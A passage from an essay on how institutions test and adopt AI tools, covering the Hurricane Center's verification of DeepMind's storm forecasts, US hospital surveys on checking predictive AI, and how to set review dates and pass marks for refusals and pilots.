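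Monitoring can detect a change but can't show its cause, because no group is left without the tool. A new virus or a shortage of nurses could also raise the number of misses. One remedy is to keep the old method running in the background, as Wong, Currey and colleagues did with the first Epic sepsis model.

### AI beside the official hurricane forecast

The US National Hurricane Center has tested AI publicly and on a large scale. Every six hours it forecasts each storm's position and wind speed for up to five days ahead. *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* reports that before the 2025 season, Google let forecasters run a model from its DeepMind laboratory on past storms. The model did well enough for the Center to consider its forecasts alongside many others during the season. In June 2025, FOX Weather's *Bryan Norcross discusses how AI will become critical forecasting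 tool* reported that AI models were not yet part of the official consensus, the blend of several models that forecasters rely on.

After the season the Center published the errors of its own forecasters and of the models. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared them only on forecasts made for the same storms at the same hours. In this table, the official forecast's average error comes first and DeepMind's second:

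| | One day ahead | Three days ahead | Five days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Position, Atlantic (nautical miles)** | 31.1 / 26.4 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 168.5 / 173.1 |
| **Position, eastern Pacific (nautical miles)** | 27.3 / 27.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 111.9 / 87.3 |
| **Wind speed, Atlantic (knots)** | 9.3 / 9.4 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 20.4 / 21.9 |
| **Wind speed, eastern Pacific (knots)** | 7.9 / 8.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

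The Center also compares every forecast with a simple formula that projects a storm's path from its recent movement and the behaviour of past storms. A forecast's skill is the percentage by which its error is smaller than the formula's. For Atlantic positions three days ahead, the formula's average error was 293.5 nautical miles, and skill was 72% for the official forecast and 77% for DeepMind's. Measuring skill this way helps avoid crediting a forecaster for a season in which storms were easy to predict.

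DeepMind forecast position better at most lead times, while the Center's forecasters were as good or better on wind speed. The evidence was thin at the longest range, with 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many for the same few storms. A second season has strengthened the evidence. WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, reports that up to 6 September DeepMind's five-day position forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than the official ones across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. On wind speed the two were about level, and a blend of models that corrects for each one's past errors was more accurate than either.

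In 2025 the Center considered DeepMind's model without building it into its consensus blend. This was warranted caution, since forecasters had only the model's results on past storms. The Center added the model to some of its blends in 2026, its operations chief, Dan Brown, told AFP (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). This was the right response to better evidence, because the model had by then been through a live season.

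The Center still does not simply publish the model's forecast, partly because models can change sharply from one run to the next. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had smaller errors overall than the official ones, but they jumped around while the Center moved its track steadily east. Officials who order evacuations need a forecast that doesn't reverse every six hours. This objection is sound because anyone can measure steadiness. Lowry says the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for it. When the gap in accuracy reaches 30%, the Center should be able to say how much accuracy it would give up for steadiness. It could also test whether averaging the model's last few runs would produce a steady forecast that is more accurate than its own.

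Some of the Center's statements deserve more scepticism. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the official forecast surpasses any individual model. But in the 2025 figures, DeepMind had a smaller average position error than the official forecast at 13 of 16 combinations of ocean and lead time. Hogsett also gives a "resounding" no when asked whether AI will replace human forecasters, who have an obvious stake in the answer. Brown's argument for keeping them is easier to check. He points out that a model doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure.

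Hogsett is right, though, to warn against judging a model by a single storm. In October 2026 DeepMind's model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would strike the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first forecast a path towards Louisiana (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). That success got national coverage, but Isaias is only one of many storms in the model's record.

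The results also support approving a model for one use at a time. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model predicted storm positions well, but its wind speed forecasts were worse than a forecast based only on past averages. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the wind error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms. A forecaster could reasonably use the model for a storm's path now and wait for live results before trusting its wind speeds.

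Few institutions can test AI as easily as storm forecasters can. They learn within five days whether a forecast was right, and the forecast doesn't change the storm's course. A triage tool's suggestions affect what nurses do and therefore what happens to patients, so comparing its predictions with outcomes is less informative once staff can see the predictions.

### How many hospitals check

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they test it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed surveys by the American Hospital Association and found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their records system in 2024. Of those, 82% had checked at least some of their models for accuracy, 74% had checked at least some for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some after installation.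 The share that checked all or most of their models rose in a year from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias.

Most of the remaining hospitals answered "don't know". On accuracy, 15% gave that answer, and only about 3% reported no check at all. The survey went to whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the sepsis model, test results are unlikely to be guiding how the hospital uses it.

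The figures may also overstate how much local testing hospitals do. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, explain that the question asked about tests on data from the hospital "or health system". A rural hospital could therefore answer yes because its parent company had tested the model in a city. A hospital could also answer yes without having compared the model with what staff would do on their own. Only about half of the hospitals replied to the survey.

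*Moving beyond the benchmarks*, citing the 2023 survey, reports that rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas are less likely to evaluate AI models. Their patients may differ most from the people whose data makers used to build the models, so these hospitals have more to gain from testing, but they have less money to pay for it.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used AI that generates text in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier, while 69% used predictive AI. The most common use of generative AI was writing notes from recordings of appointments. A hospital with a routine for checking the accuracy of its sepsis risk scores still needs a different one for these notes, which may include an invented symptom or leave out an allergy.

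### Refusals that expire

A refusal can outlast its reasons simply because nobody has the job of reopening it. To prevent this, an institution can put three things into the decision itself: a date for reviewing it, the finding or event that would reopen it sooner, and the name of a person responsible for both. The committee that was "not comfortable with AI" in emergency triage might write this instead:

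> The hospital will not use version 3 of the triage tool for adult patients before 1 October 2027. The head of emergency nursing will run it silently on all adult arrivals from January to June and report in September. If its sensitivity is at least ten percentage points above our nurses' and its specificity is no lower, overall and for each large group of patients, we will release it to one shift. If the maker brings out a new version, or another hospital publishes results at a threshold like ours, she will bring the question back within 60 days.

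The review should be scheduled for when the evidence will be ready. If the tool runs silently for six months and the analysis takes two more, the review should be about nine months away, since a review after three months would find nothing new. If the date passes without a decision, the tool should not go live by default, because a missed meeting is not evidence that the tool works. The question should instead go to the hospital's board, with an explanation from the person who missed the date.

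Naming one person matters because several bodies often share responsibility for AI. In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one body was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Several bodies can catch more problems, but each may assume that another is tracking the date. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many calls for clear ownership and for rules on retiring models, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor or retire them.

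If an institution refuses AI on principle, its reason to reconsider must be something other than accuracy. A court that refuses sentencing software because defendants have a right to a human judge might reconsider if the legislature changed the law or if defendants could choose for themselves.

A regulator can use the same method to approve a tool with restrictions, as the FDA did with Sedasys. Hospitals should also put an end date on approvals, so that continued use of a tool has to be justified.

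### Tests that settle nothing

Some institutions avoid a decision by running one pilot after another. This suits both sides for a while, because supporters can announce that the hospital is using AI and sceptics don't have to accept it. In the five-year example, at a 60% chance, a one-year test is worth 220 units. If the hospital repeats the test for a second year, even though the first settled the question, it loses another 20 units on testing and 60 in expected benefit from the year's delay. The value falls to 140, then to 60 after a third year and −20 after a fourth, which is worse than refusing at the start. A pilot should therefore have an end date, and the plan should state what the hospital will do if the tool passes, fails or gives an unclear result.

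An institution can also change the pass mark once it has seen the result. Suppose the silent run finds that the triage tool has 12 points higher sensitivity than the nurses and the same specificity, and a sceptic then objects that the tool is slower to flag older men with back pain. Nearly every tool will look worse on some measure. If a tool is as good as the nurses on 20 unrelated measures, and each has a 5% chance of making it look worse by luck, there is a 64% chance that it will look worse on at least one. Supporters may change the pass mark too. If the tool beats the nurses by four points where the plan required ten, they may call the result promising and go ahead.

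A test can reveal a danger that nobody had thought of, so a new criterion is sometimes justified. The committee can then write the criterion down, apply it to the nurses as well, and check it on new patients. It could use the next three months of silent running to test whether the sceptic is right about older men with back pain.

Small tests can mislead because people read "no harm found" as "no harm". In one month of silent running with 100 critically ill patients, chance can move the measured sensitivity by about nine percentage points in either direction, so a tool that is noticeably worse than the nurses could appear to match them. Rare harms are even harder to detect. When a test finds no cases of a harm among *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. A pilot with 300 patients and no serious harm is therefore consistent with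 serious harm to one patient in 100, or 400 people a year at a hospital that treats 40,000.

A single hospital may never see enough patients to do better than that, but a group of hospitals might. If five of them agree on a version, a definition of harm and rules for counting it, their 1,500 patients would lower the ceiling to one in 500.
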